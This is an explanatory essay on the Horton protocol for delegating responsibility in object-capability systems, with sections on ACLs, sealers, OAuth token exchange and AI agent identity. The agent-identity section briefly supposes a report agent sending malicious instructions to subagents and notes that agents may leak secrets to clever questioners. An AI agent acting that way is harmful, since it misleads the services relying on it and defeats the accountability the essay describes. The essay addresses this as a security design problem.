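# The Horton protocol: assigning responsibility when capabilities are delegated

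## Capabilities, sealed boxes and the question of whom to blame

Horton is a protocol that lets one computer program pass access to another while recording who is responsible for its use. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) presented it in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* at a security workshop in Boston in August 2007. Mark Miller then worked at Google Research, Jed Donnelley at NERSC, a supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Alan Karp at Hewlett-Packard Labs. The name stands for Higher-Order Responsibility Tracking of Objects in Networks. It is also a tribute to Dr. Seuss, whose picture book *Horton Hears a Who!* has a title that fits a protocol for establishing who did what.

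The protocol fills a gap in the object-capability approach to computer security, in which a program can use an object if and only if it holds a reference to it. This approach is good at limiting what a program can do, but much worse at showing whose program was responsible when damage occurs anyway.

### References that carry permission

An object-oriented program consists of objects, each a bundle of code and data. Objects hold references to other objects and send messages along those references. In C++, a programmer can tell the compiler to treat any integer as a pointer and then access whatever is at that address in memory. Java and other memory-safe languages forbid this, so code can get a reference only by creating the object or by receiving the reference from other code. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, uses this contrast to explain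 what it means for a reference to be unforgeable.

An object-capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and permits its use. Programmers usually shorten the term to "capability" or "ocap". A file's pathname only designates the file. Anybody can type any pathname, so the operating system needs another way to decide whether to open the file. With a capability, the system has no such decision to make. The permission can also be narrow. Someone who wants to share a file for reading only can hand over an intermediary object that handles read requests and has no method for writing.

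Memory safety alone does not make a language an object-capability language. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro exclude ordinary Java because its mutable static variables let two objects affect each other even when neither holds a reference leading to the other. The model requires that objects affect each other only through references, and that each object keep its own references private so that no other object can take them.

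Objects give each other access through ordinary messages, without an administrator editing a table of permissions. Suppose object A holds references to objects B and C, and executes `b.foo(c)`. This sends B a message named "foo" with a reference to C as its argument. Once the message arrives, B can use C as well. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro imagine B as a printer and C as the source of the information to print. The message that requests the printing also gives the printer access to what it must print.

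Such a handover, or delegation, can happen only if A already holds references to both B and C, and A's own code makes the call. Neither B nor C can force A to make it. Two groups of objects with no path of references between them can therefore never become connected, because no object can introduce them. Miller and Shapiro state the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". To find out what an untrusted program might reach, one can start from the references it holds and trace outward.

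### Solitaire with and without an access control list

Mainstream operating systems instead use access control lists (ACLs). Each resource has an ACL, which lists the users who may use it and how. In an example from Miller, Yee and Shapiro, the ACL for a file holding the message of the day lets Bob and Carol read the file and gives Alice no access. When a program asks to open the file, the operating system works out which user the program is running for and looks for that user on the list.

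The weakness lies in the step from program to user. Miller, Donnelley and Karp illustrate it with Solitaire, the card game, which runs with all the privileges of the person playing it. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a file. But under an ACL system, Miller and Shapiro observe, it could also search the player's email for interesting items and sell them on eBay without breaking any rule of the system. Asking the user to approve each access does not help much, according to Habitat Chronicles, because people soon learn to click "yes" without reading.

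*The Heart of Spritely*, a paper on a toolkit for peer-to-peer software, works through the same game under capability rules. Solitaire becomes a procedure that starts with no access, so it can only return a value. The user then creates a window and passes it in as an argument, which lets the game display itself and read the keyboard and mouse while that window is active. If the user wants the game to keep high scores, they also pass in a single open file. The game still cannot connect to the network, see other files, or record what the user types into other windows.

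Everyday systems already use this style in places. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the `cp` program receives two file names and must open the files itself, so it has to use the user's full access to the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. The `cat` program needs no other access to make the copy, although on current systems it still runs with all the user's privileges.

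An ACL can also fail when the program isn't malicious. Habitat Chronicles retells a true story from Norm Hardy, a capability pioneer, about a shared computer whose compiler had permission to write to the billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the system let it overwrite the bills. Hardy named this the confused deputy problem. The compiler was acting for both the operators and the customer, and had no way to specify which of them it was using each permission for. Under capability rules, the operators would have given the compiler one reference for billing and the customer would have supplied another for output, so it would have been clear which permission to use for each.

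### Prevention, blame and the wiki

Proactive control means limiting in advance what harm a program can do, while reactive control means finding who caused a harm and stopping that party's access. A party is whoever can be held responsible, such as a person or a company. Miller and colleagues ask only for a notion of blame that is workable for deciding whose access to suspend, and make no claim about legal or moral guilt.

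Their example is a wiki, a website whose pages visitors can edit. An untrusted user can edit the current pages but only read the history of past versions. If the user posts abuse, somebody restores the page from the history and suspends the user's account. The restriction on the history is the proactive part, and it allows the wiki to let untrusted users edit pages because their changes can be undone.

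An earlier draft, dated 10 May 2007, treated proactive and reactive control side by side. Miller and colleagues gave read-only access as an example of prevention, and knowing who posted spam as the basis for suspending that person. The published version makes the stronger point that reactive control depends on proactive control. Suspension prevents a second offence but not the first, so a system that relies on it must be able to survive at least one offence from everyone it admits. If a vandal could erase a wiki's history as well as its pages, the owner would know whom to suspend but could not restore the wiki.

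Wiki communities reached much the same rule through practice. MeatballWiki, a site about running online communities, advises operators to record every potentially damaging change so that anyone can undo it, on the reasoning that more people want to repair a site than wreck it. The same page acknowledges that some acts are irreversible and that the emotional harm may be too. Only prevention works in cases like Solitaire, because once the game has sold a player's email, no backup can make it private again and learning who wrote the game helps little.

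ACL systems suit reactive control because they log every action under a user's identity. They are weaker at preventive control, as the Solitaire example shows. Capability systems are better at preventive control but worse at reactive control.

### A permission that works for any holder

A capability works for whoever holds it. Habitat Chronicles compares it to a bearer instrument, a document whose value belongs to the person who holds it. After A calls `b.foo(c)`, both A and B hold a reference to C. A message that later reaches C consists of a method name and arguments, and nothing in it identifies the sender.

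Suppose Carol owns a wiki page, C, while Alice and Bob own programs A and B. Spam appears on the page. Carol cannot tell from the message whether A or B sent it, and if both use the same reference to C, she cannot block one without blocking the other. She may never have heard of Bob. A 1987 criticism of capabilities made essentially this point. Twenty years later, Miller and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet refuted it, although many other historical criticisms of capabilities had been refuted.

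Programmers had partial remedies. Alice can keep her reference to C and give Bob a forwarder, an object she owns that relays his messages to C and that she can switch off. Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace forwarders to work by Redell in 1974. A forwarder can also log each message, which gives Alice a record of what Bob did. But the forwarder and its log belong to Alice, and every message still reaches Carol through Alice, so Carol has only Alice's word that Bob was responsible for any of them. According to the May 2007 draft, the older devices gave Alice no way to ask Carol to issue Bob access for which he answers separately. Horton aims to provide this among parties who do not trust one another.

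### Sealers and unsealers

If Carol is to issue something to Bob, her program needs a stand-in for "Bob": something that other people can refer to freely and that only Bob can act as. The capability world had a suitable device long before Horton. Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, described a function that produces a fresh pair of operations, Seal and Unseal, each time a program calls it. Applying Seal to an object *x* yields a new object, a closed box. Any attempt to do something with the box other than apply the matching Unseal results in an error. Applying the matching Unseal returns *x*, and applying that same Unseal to anything its partner did not seal is again an error. In symbols, for the *i*-th pair:

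Unseal*ᵢ*(Seal*ᵢ*(*x*)) = *x*

The Spritely Institute, which develops the toolkit mentioned above, illustrates this in its documentation with two rival lunch services. Each creates its own sealer and unsealer. The first service seals a chickpea salad and gets it back with its unsealer. The rival seals melted ice cream. Spritely's version also has a third operation, which checks whether a box came from the first service's sealer. It returns true for the salad and false for the ice cream. By Morris's rule, the first service's unsealer would fail on the rival's box.

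Suppose Bob creates a matching sealer and unsealer, gives everyone the sealer and keeps the unsealer. Carol can use Bob's sealer to put a reference to one of her objects in a box, then ask Alice to deliver the box. Alice can carry the box, copy her reference to it or throw it away, but she cannot use what is inside.

This resembles public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only his private key can decrypt it. Bob's sealer corresponds to the public key and his unsealer to the private key. Horton uses such a pair as each party's identity, with a Who object as the public half and a Be object as the private half.

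The resemblance is limited because sealers involve no cryptography, as the Spritely documentation stresses. The box stays shut because the programming language offers no operation that would open it, so the protection is only as good as the language system underneath. The advantage is that the box can hold more than data. In Monte, a programming language with the same device, it can hold any object, including a working capability, according to the language's documentation.

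A box made with a public sealer also doesn't show who made it. Morris observed in 1973 that when everyone can seal and only one party can unseal, that party can be sure nobody else will read the contents but cannot count on the contents having any particular properties. Bob may open a box that Alice describes as Carol's and get an object that Alice built. A private sealer with a public unsealer gives something like a signature, which shows origin but hides nothing. A protocol must therefore do more than seal a single box to provide both secrecy and a known origin.

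### Delegating responsibility

Miller and colleagues separate two abilities that existing systems offered and combine them into one that, they argue, was missing.

Delegating authority means passing on access. When Alice's program gives Bob's program a bare reference to Carol's wiki page, Bob can edit the page, but Carol has no record that he made the edits. An ACL system assigns responsibility by attaching a party's name to an action, as when it logs an edit under Bob's account, but it gives Alice no easy way to give him access. In the ACL systems known to Miller, Yee and Shapiro, changing a resource's access control list requires a special right over that resource, such as ownership, and Alice may have permission to edit the page without having that right.

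In Horton, delegating responsibility means "delegating authority coupled with assigning responsibility for using that authority". Suppose Alice lets Bob edit the page. Carol records Bob's edits as his, and if he fills the page with spam, she can cut him off while Alice carries on working. Alice is still answerable for her own actions, but she is no longer answerable to Carol for Bob's, provided that Carol has grounds to believe Bob is a separate party and not Alice under another name.

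The 2007 paper's claim that no way to delegate responsibility existed before Horton is too strong, since its own review of related work credits two earlier systems outside the object-capability family, Petmail and SPKI, with some of the same features. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that object-capability systems lacked a general way to delegate responsibility between mutually suspicious parties, and that Horton provides one. Horton places additional objects between the existing ones, so that A, B and C can run unmodified and A can still execute `b.foo(c)` as if the additional objects were not there.

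## The case for recording a user's identity with every action

Many organisations would see no need for Horton, because they already record a user's identity with every action. Each person logs in, and the system attaches their name to whatever their programs do. If something goes wrong, an auditor finds the name in the log and an administrator suspends the account.

When a system records the user's identity with every action, the log shows which user acted, no matter how they got access. The system checks that identity on every request, so a single suspension stops the user everywhere. The identity also usually belongs to someone the organisation employs and can discipline.

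The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) turned the approach into official requirements. The department used them to rate the security of commercial computer systems. For accountability, a system had to identify who was requesting each access and attach that identity to every active element that performed a security-relevant action. It also had to keep a log that let investigators trace those actions to the responsible party, and protect the log from alteration or destruction.

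ACLs also make it easy to find out who could have reached a particular file. Karger (1988), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, observed that a security officer investigating an incident usually starts with the compromised object and needs to know who has access to it. The officer reads one list in an ACL system, but would have to search every user's capabilities in a capability system. Karger thought this explained why most commercial systems used ACLs.

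The Defense Department's requirements were a problem for capability systems, in which messages don't name their sender. Gligor, Huskamp and colleagues (1987) examined whether such systems could meet the 1983 version of the criteria in *Traditional Capability-Based Systems*. They wrote the report as background for the government teams that evaluated new products, so its conclusions mattered to anyone hoping to sell a capability system to the military. The capability designers who reviewed early drafts included Norm Hardy, who named the confused deputy problem.

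Miller and colleagues cite this 1987 source for the unrefuted criticism about blame. They add that the lack of a record had led some people to give up the benefits of capabilities altogether.

### Checking a list before a capability works

In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed a way to combine capabilities with ACLs. Karger's thesis, which Herbert supervised, develops the same design, SCAP. In SCAP, a user who holds a capability must also appear on the object's ACL. The security kernel, the trusted core of the operating system, checks the list the first time a running program uses a capability. It then saves the result so later uses are fast. If somebody changes the list, the kernel discards the saved result and checks again.

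Karger gives the example of a program that calculates missile trajectories. A user, U, runs the program and gives it a capability for some secret data. But another user, V, wrote the program and designed it to save a copy of that capability in a file. V later runs the program and retrieves the copy. V could then read the data in an ordinary capability system, but SCAP's kernel blocks V from using the capability because the data's ACL gives V no access.

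The check doesn't stop every theft. Karger points out that the program could copy the data itself into a second object that V may read. He relied on a separate system of secrecy levels to prevent that.

Karger used "traceability of access" to mean being able to find out who has access to an object. SCAP makes this as easy as it is in an ACL system, but a capability that Alice passes to Bob will not work until somebody puts Bob on the object's list. Alice therefore depends again on whoever controls the list. Horton is meant to preserve the ability to delegate with an ordinary message, which SCAP gives up to add identity to capabilities.

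In Karger's design for commercial systems, the kernel also logs who ran each certified transaction, which transaction it was and what authorised it. The system can then use this history to decide what to allow next. One of his example rules lets Jones run a transaction only if two other people have each run one of two earlier transactions. Searching the whole log each time would be slow, so each completed transaction produces a single-use token that is a copy of its log entry, including the user's name.

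A rule like this depends on how accurately the names identify people. Karger noted that an administrator could give one person three user codes and the computer could not detect it.

### Responsibility and credit

A name in a log can mean that someone performed an action or that they must answer for it. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) draws a related distinction between authentication for assigning responsibility and for giving credit. A file server that receives a request to delete a file must check whose authority supports the request. The organizer of a contest to factor a large number needs to know who deserves the prize. Abadi showed that a protocol can be adequate for assigning responsibility but not for giving credit.

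In one of his examples, Alice creates a temporary pair of keys: a public key K and a secret key K⁻¹. She uses her permanent key to sign a statement that K is hers, then uses K⁻¹ to sign a message M:

Message 1: (K, Alice, server, time), signed with Alice's permanent key

Message 2: M, signed with K⁻¹ and encrypted for the server

The server can hold Alice responsible for M because she has vouched for K. But suppose an attacker intercepts both messages. The attacker signs the same K with their own permanent key, sends that in place of message 1, and forwards message 2 under their own name. The server then attributes M to the attacker. In a contest, the attacker wins the prize with Alice's answer. If the server is only assigning responsibility, the attacker has mostly accepted the blame for Alice's message, though they have also kept her from reaching the server.

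Alice can prevent the attack by including her name in what she signs with K⁻¹. The attacker cannot produce the same proof with a different name, because they do not have K⁻¹.

Identity logging is mostly about responsibility, and a person can be responsible for an action that someone else took. If Alice gives her private key, K⁻¹, to an assistant, the server can still hold her responsible for the assistant's requests. Abadi compares this to letting a friend withdraw money from your bank account. He adds that it may be better for the server to be able to identify the delegate. The server can then suspend the assistant without suspending Alice.

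### Identities for AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks, have made this problem more common. An O'Reilly article describes an agent that uses a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent to book a meeting, summarise a financial report and email the highlights to three people. The logs may record that one service called another, but not who authorised the email agent to read the report. If the agents share a service account (an account for software instead of a person), all their actions look the same in the logs.

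The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity and record it alongside the user's. In the 1980s, Karger considered a similar problem, in which a user calls one network server and that server must call another to do its job. He proposed passing the user's authentication from server to server.

A common way to do this today is OAuth, a set of standards for giving software limited access to online services. The software presents an access token, a piece of data that a service uses to determine what to allow. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in January 2020, defines how a program can exchange one token for another.

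Suppose Alice asks an agent to prepare a report, and the agent needs to use a separate chart service. The agent sends a "subject token" representing Alice to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. The agent can also send an "actor token" representing itself, and can specify the service and access it needs. The server checks the tokens and either issues a new one or refuses the request.

Jones and colleagues let the new token take one of two forms. With impersonation, it identifies only Alice, and the chart service cannot distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, it identifies both Alice and the agent acting for her. The standard leaves the choice to the authorisation server, so a system can comply and still produce logs with no record of an agent.

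When the authorisation server chooses delegation, a JSON Web Token, a common token format, can carry the agent's identity in a field named "act", short for "actor". These fields can be nested to show a chain. If the report agent passes the chart work to a subagent, the relevant part of the subagent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "chart-subagent",
    "act": {
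      "sub": "report-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (for "subject") names Alice, on whose behalf the agents are working. The outer "act" names the chart subagent, which is acting now. The inner "act" names the report agent, which acted before it.

A server deciding whether to grant access may use the token's top-level fields, including Alice's name, and the identity of the current actor, the chart subagent. It must not use the report agent's entry, because earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard.

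Suppose the chart service learns that the report agent has been giving malicious instructions to its subagents. It can record the report agent's name, but under this rule it cannot use that name as a reason to refuse the token. It can block Alice or the chart subagent, though possibly neither is at fault. The authorisation server could stop issuing tokens to the report agent, but that might not affect tokens already in use. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one.

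The history may also be hard to verify. The standard does not require each actor to sign its own step, so whoever reads the token has to trust the authorisation server's record of the chain. Signed delegation chains address this by having each party sign the grant it makes.

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026, which are working proposals and not adopted standards, try to make the "act" field more useful. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents acting for users across several kinds of token, including a way to mark each actor's entity type. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining six sets of rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors across token exchanges. Some of these reveal every actor, while others reveal only part of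 the chain or just the current actor.

The O'Reilly article promotes its author's own proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol. The protocol's tokens carry an agent's identity, its reduced permissions and a record of where they came from, so the tokens become part of the audit evidence. The article argues that identity alone is not enough, since an agent can prove who it is and still do something no human authorised.

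It is also unclear what an agent's identity should refer to. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a 2026 Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, considers a task that a new copy of an agent performs once an hour and finishes in seconds. If every copy has its own identity, suspending one does not stop the next, but if all the copies share an identity, nobody can tell from the log which one went wrong.

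An agent also needs a secret, such as a private key, to prove its identity, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep secrets from people who ask cleverly enough. They expect many services to fall back on the identity of the user who gave the agent its task. Every action would then be logged under Alice's name again, although they also hold in the draft that an agent can never be the responsible party.

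### When the logged name belongs to someone else

Even without AI agents, people undermine identity logging by sharing passwords. Bucci and colleagues describe Bob, who can read one of Alice's files and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the file's ACL, and she is away. Bob could wait for her, but he is more likely to give Carol his password. The log will then record Carol's actions under Bob's name.

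Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, imagines a chief executive who needs a file for the next day's board meeting. The system administrator has gone home, so nobody can grant access properly. An employee says, "But here, use my account."

In these examples, the rules block something that people have a legitimate reason to do, and sharing a password is the quickest way around the rules. This makes sharing tempting, but the examples are invented and do not show how often it happens.

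A defender of identity logging could reply that the log still assigns responsibility correctly. Bob chose to share his password, so he should answer for what Carol did with it. In Abadi's terms, he let a friend use his bank account. This is reasonable, but password sharing makes the log much less useful for suspending anyone. Alice can stop Carol only by disabling Bob's account or making him change his password, and she may not even know that Carol exists. Bob's password probably also gave Carol access to much more than the one file.

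Stricter login checks would only partly help. Even if Bob could not share his password, he could open the file himself and send Carol the contents, or run a program that forwards her requests, and each access would still appear under his name. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems should not try to forbid people from passing on access, because this mainly pushes them towards methods that hide who is responsible. They mention an experimental system, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, that warned users when a delegation would break company policy but let them go ahead if they gave a reason, which removed a motive for sharing passwords.

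Alan Karp, one of Horton's inventors, edited the draft, so it is not a neutral assessment. But its example of Bob and Carol doesn't depend on accepting capabilities. Anyone running an ACL system could face the same problem.

### When everyone follows the rules

An identity log can also leave out a responsible person even when nobody shares a password. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice has put Bob on the ACL of one of her files on a Linux computer. Bob wants to work on the file with Carol, so he asks Alice to add her too, and Alice does.

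The log records that Alice added Carol, but not that Bob asked her to. If Carol later misuses the file, the log will correctly identify Carol as the user and Alice as the person who gave her access. But Alice agreed because she trusted Bob, and she may not know Carol at all. She can remove Carol from the list, but unless she remembers Bob's request, she has no reason to be more careful about the next person he recommends.

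The missing information also causes trouble if Bob asks Alice to revoke Carol's access. Alice has to rely on memory to know whether Carol got that access through Bob, and so whether he is entitled to end it.

Alice could partly fix this case by writing "requested by Bob" beside Carol's name, but she would have to remember to do it, and Bob could deny having asked. The nested "act" field can record an intermediary like Bob automatically, although a server following the current standard could not use Bob's entry to decide whether to let Carol in.

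Bucci and colleagues conclude that a log should record who delegated which permissions to whom and when, as well as who did what, to what and when. An ACL system could be extended to do this, but it would have to track each grant of access from one person to the next instead of relying on the current user's name alone.

### Why auditors still want a person

Capability designers have their own problem because auditors usually need to name a person. *A thought on principals* (Shapiro, 2025), sent to an online group in September, suggested that a capability system could label the set of capabilities each user receives on logging in and record that label for audits. Ben Laurie, a security engineer, objected that an auditor looking for a missing million dollars wants to know who took it, and that being told "it was this bag of caps" would not help.

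Laurie accepted that he had misunderstood the proposal after another participant explained that each user would have a separate label. Karp argued that because people can share their credentials, no system can establish who did something, only whom to hold responsible. Laurie agreed that nobody can know for certain who made a computer act, and said that auditors don't want to hear this.

Karp replied that auditors just want someone to blame, and that anybody who shares their credentials should expect to be blamed. Another participant did not want to be blamed for what a thief did with stolen credentials. Karp asked whether they should be blamed if the thief got the credentials because they had clicked on a phishing link. The participant thought this was too simple, since even security professionals make such mistakes.

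Laurie is right that a record of responsibility is of little use if it never leads to a real person or organisation. This is a strong argument for keeping verified identities, even with Horton. Carol can use Horton to identify which Who object to blame, but somebody must still establish who is behind it. Laurie's point is a much weaker argument for recording only the current user's name, because an auditor investigating Alice's file would want to know about Bob's request as well as Carol's actions.

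A name's usefulness also depends on who checked it. Bucci and colleagues point out that an online identity may mean little to you unless you, or an organisation you belong to, have vetted it. A company can vet its own staff, so identity logging works best within a company. If Bob works for a different company, Alice's system can still record his name, but she may have to rely on his employer to find and stop him.

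## How Horton passes a capability and assigns responsibility for it

Horton has no central list of users. Alice, Bob and Carol each run their own code, keep their own logs and decide whose requests to accept.

Miller and colleagues explain the protocol with a single example, the call `b.foo(c)`, in which A belongs to Alice, B to Bob and C to Carol. B receives an indirect reference to C, which goes through an object that Carol has made for Bob alone.

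### Who and Be objects

Every party has a public sealer, called its Who object, and a private unsealer, called its Be object. Bob's Who has a `seal` operation, and his Be object, BeBob, has an `unseal` operation.

Any program that holds BeBob can act as Bob. Horton therefore cannot tell Bob from a thief who has BeBob, just as a login system cannot tell him from someone who has his password.

Other parties use Bob's Who both to label him and to seal things for him. When Carol gives Bob access to something, she labels and seals the access with his Who, so only the party she will blame can open the box.

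The label is an object, not a human-readable name. *Horton in JavaScript* (2023), a short runnable version of the protocol by the GitHub user tvcutsem, attaches text to each Who so that the logs can print "Bob". But whoever creates a Who chooses its text, so Alice could create a second identity and give it the text "Bob" too. A person reading the log could not tell the two identities apart, although a program still could because they are different objects.

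Frederickson's *WIP Horton implementation in Goblins* describes a version without readable labels, because sealers in Goblins, the Spritely Institute's programming toolkit, have no distinguishable form that a log can print. Frederickson hopes to add petnames, private names that each user assigns to the identities they deal with, like entries in a phone's contact list. If Carol picks the name "Bob" herself, Alice cannot attach it to someone else in Carol's log. In their May 2007 draft, Miller and colleagues also recommended petnames for future versions.

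Horton also depends on correct sealers, which are harder to build than they may appear. In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell studied a common way to build a sealer from ordinary objects, in which the sealer and unsealer share a storage slot. To open a box, the unsealer clears the slot, tells the box to write its contents there, and then reads the slot.

Stefan and Mitchell used Murϕ, a program that checks every state a small model can reach, to confirm a flaw that Murray had found earlier. Suppose an attacker gives the unsealer a fake box. If someone else triggers a genuine box just after the unsealer clears the slot, the genuine contents go into the slot and the unsealer returns them to the attacker. This can happen only when several operations run at the same time. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the attack in a restricted, asynchronous part of the programming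 language E, but note that it does not work in the full language.

In their fix, each box writes a reference to itself alongside its contents, so that the unsealer can check that it is reading from the right box. The JavaScript version replaces the shared slot with a private table that matches each box to its contents.

### Proxies and stubs

Before A makes its call, Alice has one connection to Bob and another to Carol. Each connection has a proxy at Alice's end and a stub at the other end. A's reference `b` actually points to a proxy, P1, which sends messages to Bob's stub, S1, which passes them to B. Its reference `c` points to another proxy, P2, which leads to C through Carol's stub, S2. Miller and colleagues write the two paths as A→P1→S1→B and A→P2→S2→C.

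Every proxy and stub carries the Who of the party at the other end:

| Object | Whose side it is on | Whom that party blames | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Alice's | Bob | S1 |
| S1 | Bob's | Alice | B |
| P2 | Alice's | Carol | S2 |
| S2 | Carol's | Alice | C |

When a message travels from A to B, P1 logs Bob as responsible for serving the request, and S1 logs Alice as responsible for making it. Bob can therefore blame Alice for an abusive request, and Alice can blame Bob for bad service. Either can also end the relationship alone, Alice by shutting off her proxies that carry Bob's Who, and Bob by shutting off his stubs that carry Alice's.

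The logs identify parties, not individual programs. If Alice has twenty objects that share P1, Bob's log attributes all their messages to Alice. If Alice wants to know which of them misbehaved, she has to check her own records. This is reasonable among parties who do not trust each other, since Bob cannot check what happens inside Alice's system.

A stub also holds its owner's Be object, which it needs to wrap and unwrap gifts. The May 2007 draft gave each proxy a Be object as well, but the proxy code never used it, and the published version leaves it out.

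### From the call to Carol's new stub

A executes `b.foo(c)`, which sends the "foo" message to P1 with P2 as its argument. P1 has no method named "foo". In E, the language Miller and colleagues use for their code, a programmer can give an object a "match" clause that handles any message its named methods do not. Stefan and Mitchell liken this to Java's Proxy feature. P1's match clause receives the message's name and argument list, which here contains only P2.

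P1 looks inside P2 for Carol's stub, S2, and Carol's Who. If P1 passed P2 straight to Bob instead, P2 would be an ordinary forwarder, and Carol would log Bob's messages as Alice's.

In the simplified code, P1 gets these by sending P2 a `getGuts` message. That would be unsafe in practice, because A also holds a reference to P2 and could send it the same message. A faulty or malicious A could then take S2 and use it without going through Alice's log, or give it to anyone it could reach, and Carol would blame Alice for the consequences.

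Real implementations use rights amplification, in which two things together give a program access that neither gives alone. In the JavaScript version, each party has a private table listing the stub and the Who behind each of its proxies. P1 can look up S2 because it has P2 and can use the table. A also has P2 but can't look up S2 without the table.

P1 now sends S2 the message `intro(whoBob)`. P1 already has Bob's Who because it is labeled with it. With this message, Alice asks Carol to create a stub for Bob to use.

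Alice could skip the introduction and give Bob S2 itself, but Carol would then have good reason to blame Alice for everything Bob did with it. Alice uses the introduction to avoid that blame.

When S2 receives the message, it creates a new stub, S3. Like S2, S3 leads to C and holds Carol's Be object, but it carries Bob's Who instead of Alice's. Carol will attribute anything that arrives through S3 to Bob. She settles this before he sends any messages, so his messages do not need to contain a name.

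Miller and colleagues identify this as a good point for Carol to check and log the introduction. She could refuse it if, for example, she has already suspended Bob. If she accepts, she can log that Alice asked her to let Bob in, which an ordinary access control list has no place to record.

Carol has a record of the introduction only if she logs it. The stub S3 contains Bob's Who but nothing about Alice, so without a log entry, Carol could see that Bob was responsible for spam but not who had introduced him.

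S2 next calls a function named `wrap`, which turns S3 into a sealed gift for Bob, and returns the gift to P1. Alice holds the gift but cannot open it. If she discards it, Bob never receives S3, although S3 still exists. Carol's log entry therefore shows that Alice requested access for Bob, but not whether he received it.

P1 pairs the gift with Carol's Who and substitutes this pair for P2 in the original message. P1 then sends S1 a `deliver` message containing the name "foo" and the pair. Alice is in effect telling Bob that the gift contains access to something of Carol's.

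### Wrapping and unwrapping the gift

The simplest gift would be S3 in a box sealed with Bob's Who. Horton's gift is more elaborate, so that Alice cannot use S3 in Bob's name or pass off a stub of her own as Carol's. It contains a function that Bob must call to collect S3 from Carol. In pseudocode:

```
# Carol's side
wrap(stub, whoReceiver, beMe):
    define provide(replyBox):
        fill = beMe.unseal(replyBox)
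        fill(stub)
    return whoReceiver.seal(provide)

# Bob's side
unwrap(gift, whoGiver, beMe):
    provide = beMe.unseal(gift)
    received = nothing
    define fill(stub):
        received = stub
    replyBox = whoGiver.seal(fill)
    provide(replyBox)
    return received
```

Carol's code runs `wrap` with S3, Bob's Who and BeCarol. This creates a closure, `provide`, a function that keeps access to S3 and BeCarol because both were available where it was created. Bob can call `provide` later, but he cannot look inside it and take BeCarol. Carol's code seals `provide` with Bob's Who, and the resulting box is the gift.

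When the gift, a sealed box, reaches S1, Bob's code calls `unwrap` with the gift, Carol's Who and BeBob. `unwrap` opens the box with BeBob and finds the function `provide`. So far, Bob has only Alice's word that `provide` came from Carol, since anyone can seal a box with his public Who.

Bob's code therefore creates a function, `fill`, that stores its argument in the variable `received`. It seals `fill` in a second box with Carol's Who and passes the box to `provide`. On Carol's side, `provide` opens the box with BeCarol and calls `fill` with S3. `fill` runs on Bob's side and stores S3 in `received`. When `provide` finishes, `unwrap` returns S3.

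| Function | Who creates it | Whose Who seals it | Who can open the box | Who calls the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `provide` | Carol | Bob's | Bob | Bob |
| `fill` | Bob | Carol's | Carol | Carol |

Alice carries `provide` in its box but never handles `fill`. Once Bob has opened the gift, his code and Carol's communicate directly, so S3 never passes through Alice.

This still follows the rule that only connectivity begets connectivity. Alice already had references to both Bob's stub and Carol's, and she connected them by delivering the box.

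The exchange fails if Alice makes her own `provide`, seals it with Bob's Who and claims that it came from Carol. When Bob calls it, her function receives a box that she cannot open, so it cannot call `fill`, and `received` stays empty. The published code does not check for this, so it would build a proxy with nothing behind it and label that proxy with Carol's Who. Bob might then blame Carol when the proxy does not work. An implementation should reject an empty result before giving anything to B.

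If the exchange succeeds, S1 creates a new proxy, P3, which leads to S3 and carries Carol's Who. S1 then sends B an ordinary message, `foo(p3)`, with the new proxy as its argument. E has an operation for this, `E.call`, which sends an object any message whose name and arguments the program computes at runtime. The new path is B→P3→S3→C.

### What each party has at the end

In the JavaScript version's test, B responds to "foo" by immediately sending C a message named "hi" over the new path. The message goes first to P3, which logs that Bob is asking Carol for something. P3 passes it to S3, which logs that the request came from Bob and delivers it to C.

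| Party | Proxies and stubs held | Logged while passing "foo" | Logged when B sends "hi" to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | P1, labelled Bob; P2, labelled Carol | She asked Bob to perform "foo" | Nothing |
| Bob | S1, labelled Alice; P3, labelled Carol | Alice asked him to perform "foo" | He asked Carol to perform "hi" |
| Carol | S2, labelled Alice; S3, labelled Bob | Alice asked her to accept Bob | Bob asked her to perform "hi" |

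Alice has no entry for "hi" because the message never passes through her system. Horton gives the record of Bob's actions to Carol, who owns the object and has the most reason to want that record.

If Bob abuses his access, Carol shuts off S3 and any other stubs that carry his Who, while S2 continues to work for Alice. If C turns out to be unreliable, Bob can likewise shut off P3 and his other proxies for Carol without ending his dealings with Alice.

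Carol got Bob's Who from Alice, who can create as many Who objects as she likes, so Bob could be Alice under another name. Until Carol has reason to believe he isn't, it makes sense for her to hold Alice responsible for Bob's actions too.

The separate labels are still worth recording from the beginning. If Carol discovers a month later that Bob is an independent person, she can check her log to see which actions were his. Bob can do the same with his entries about Carol.

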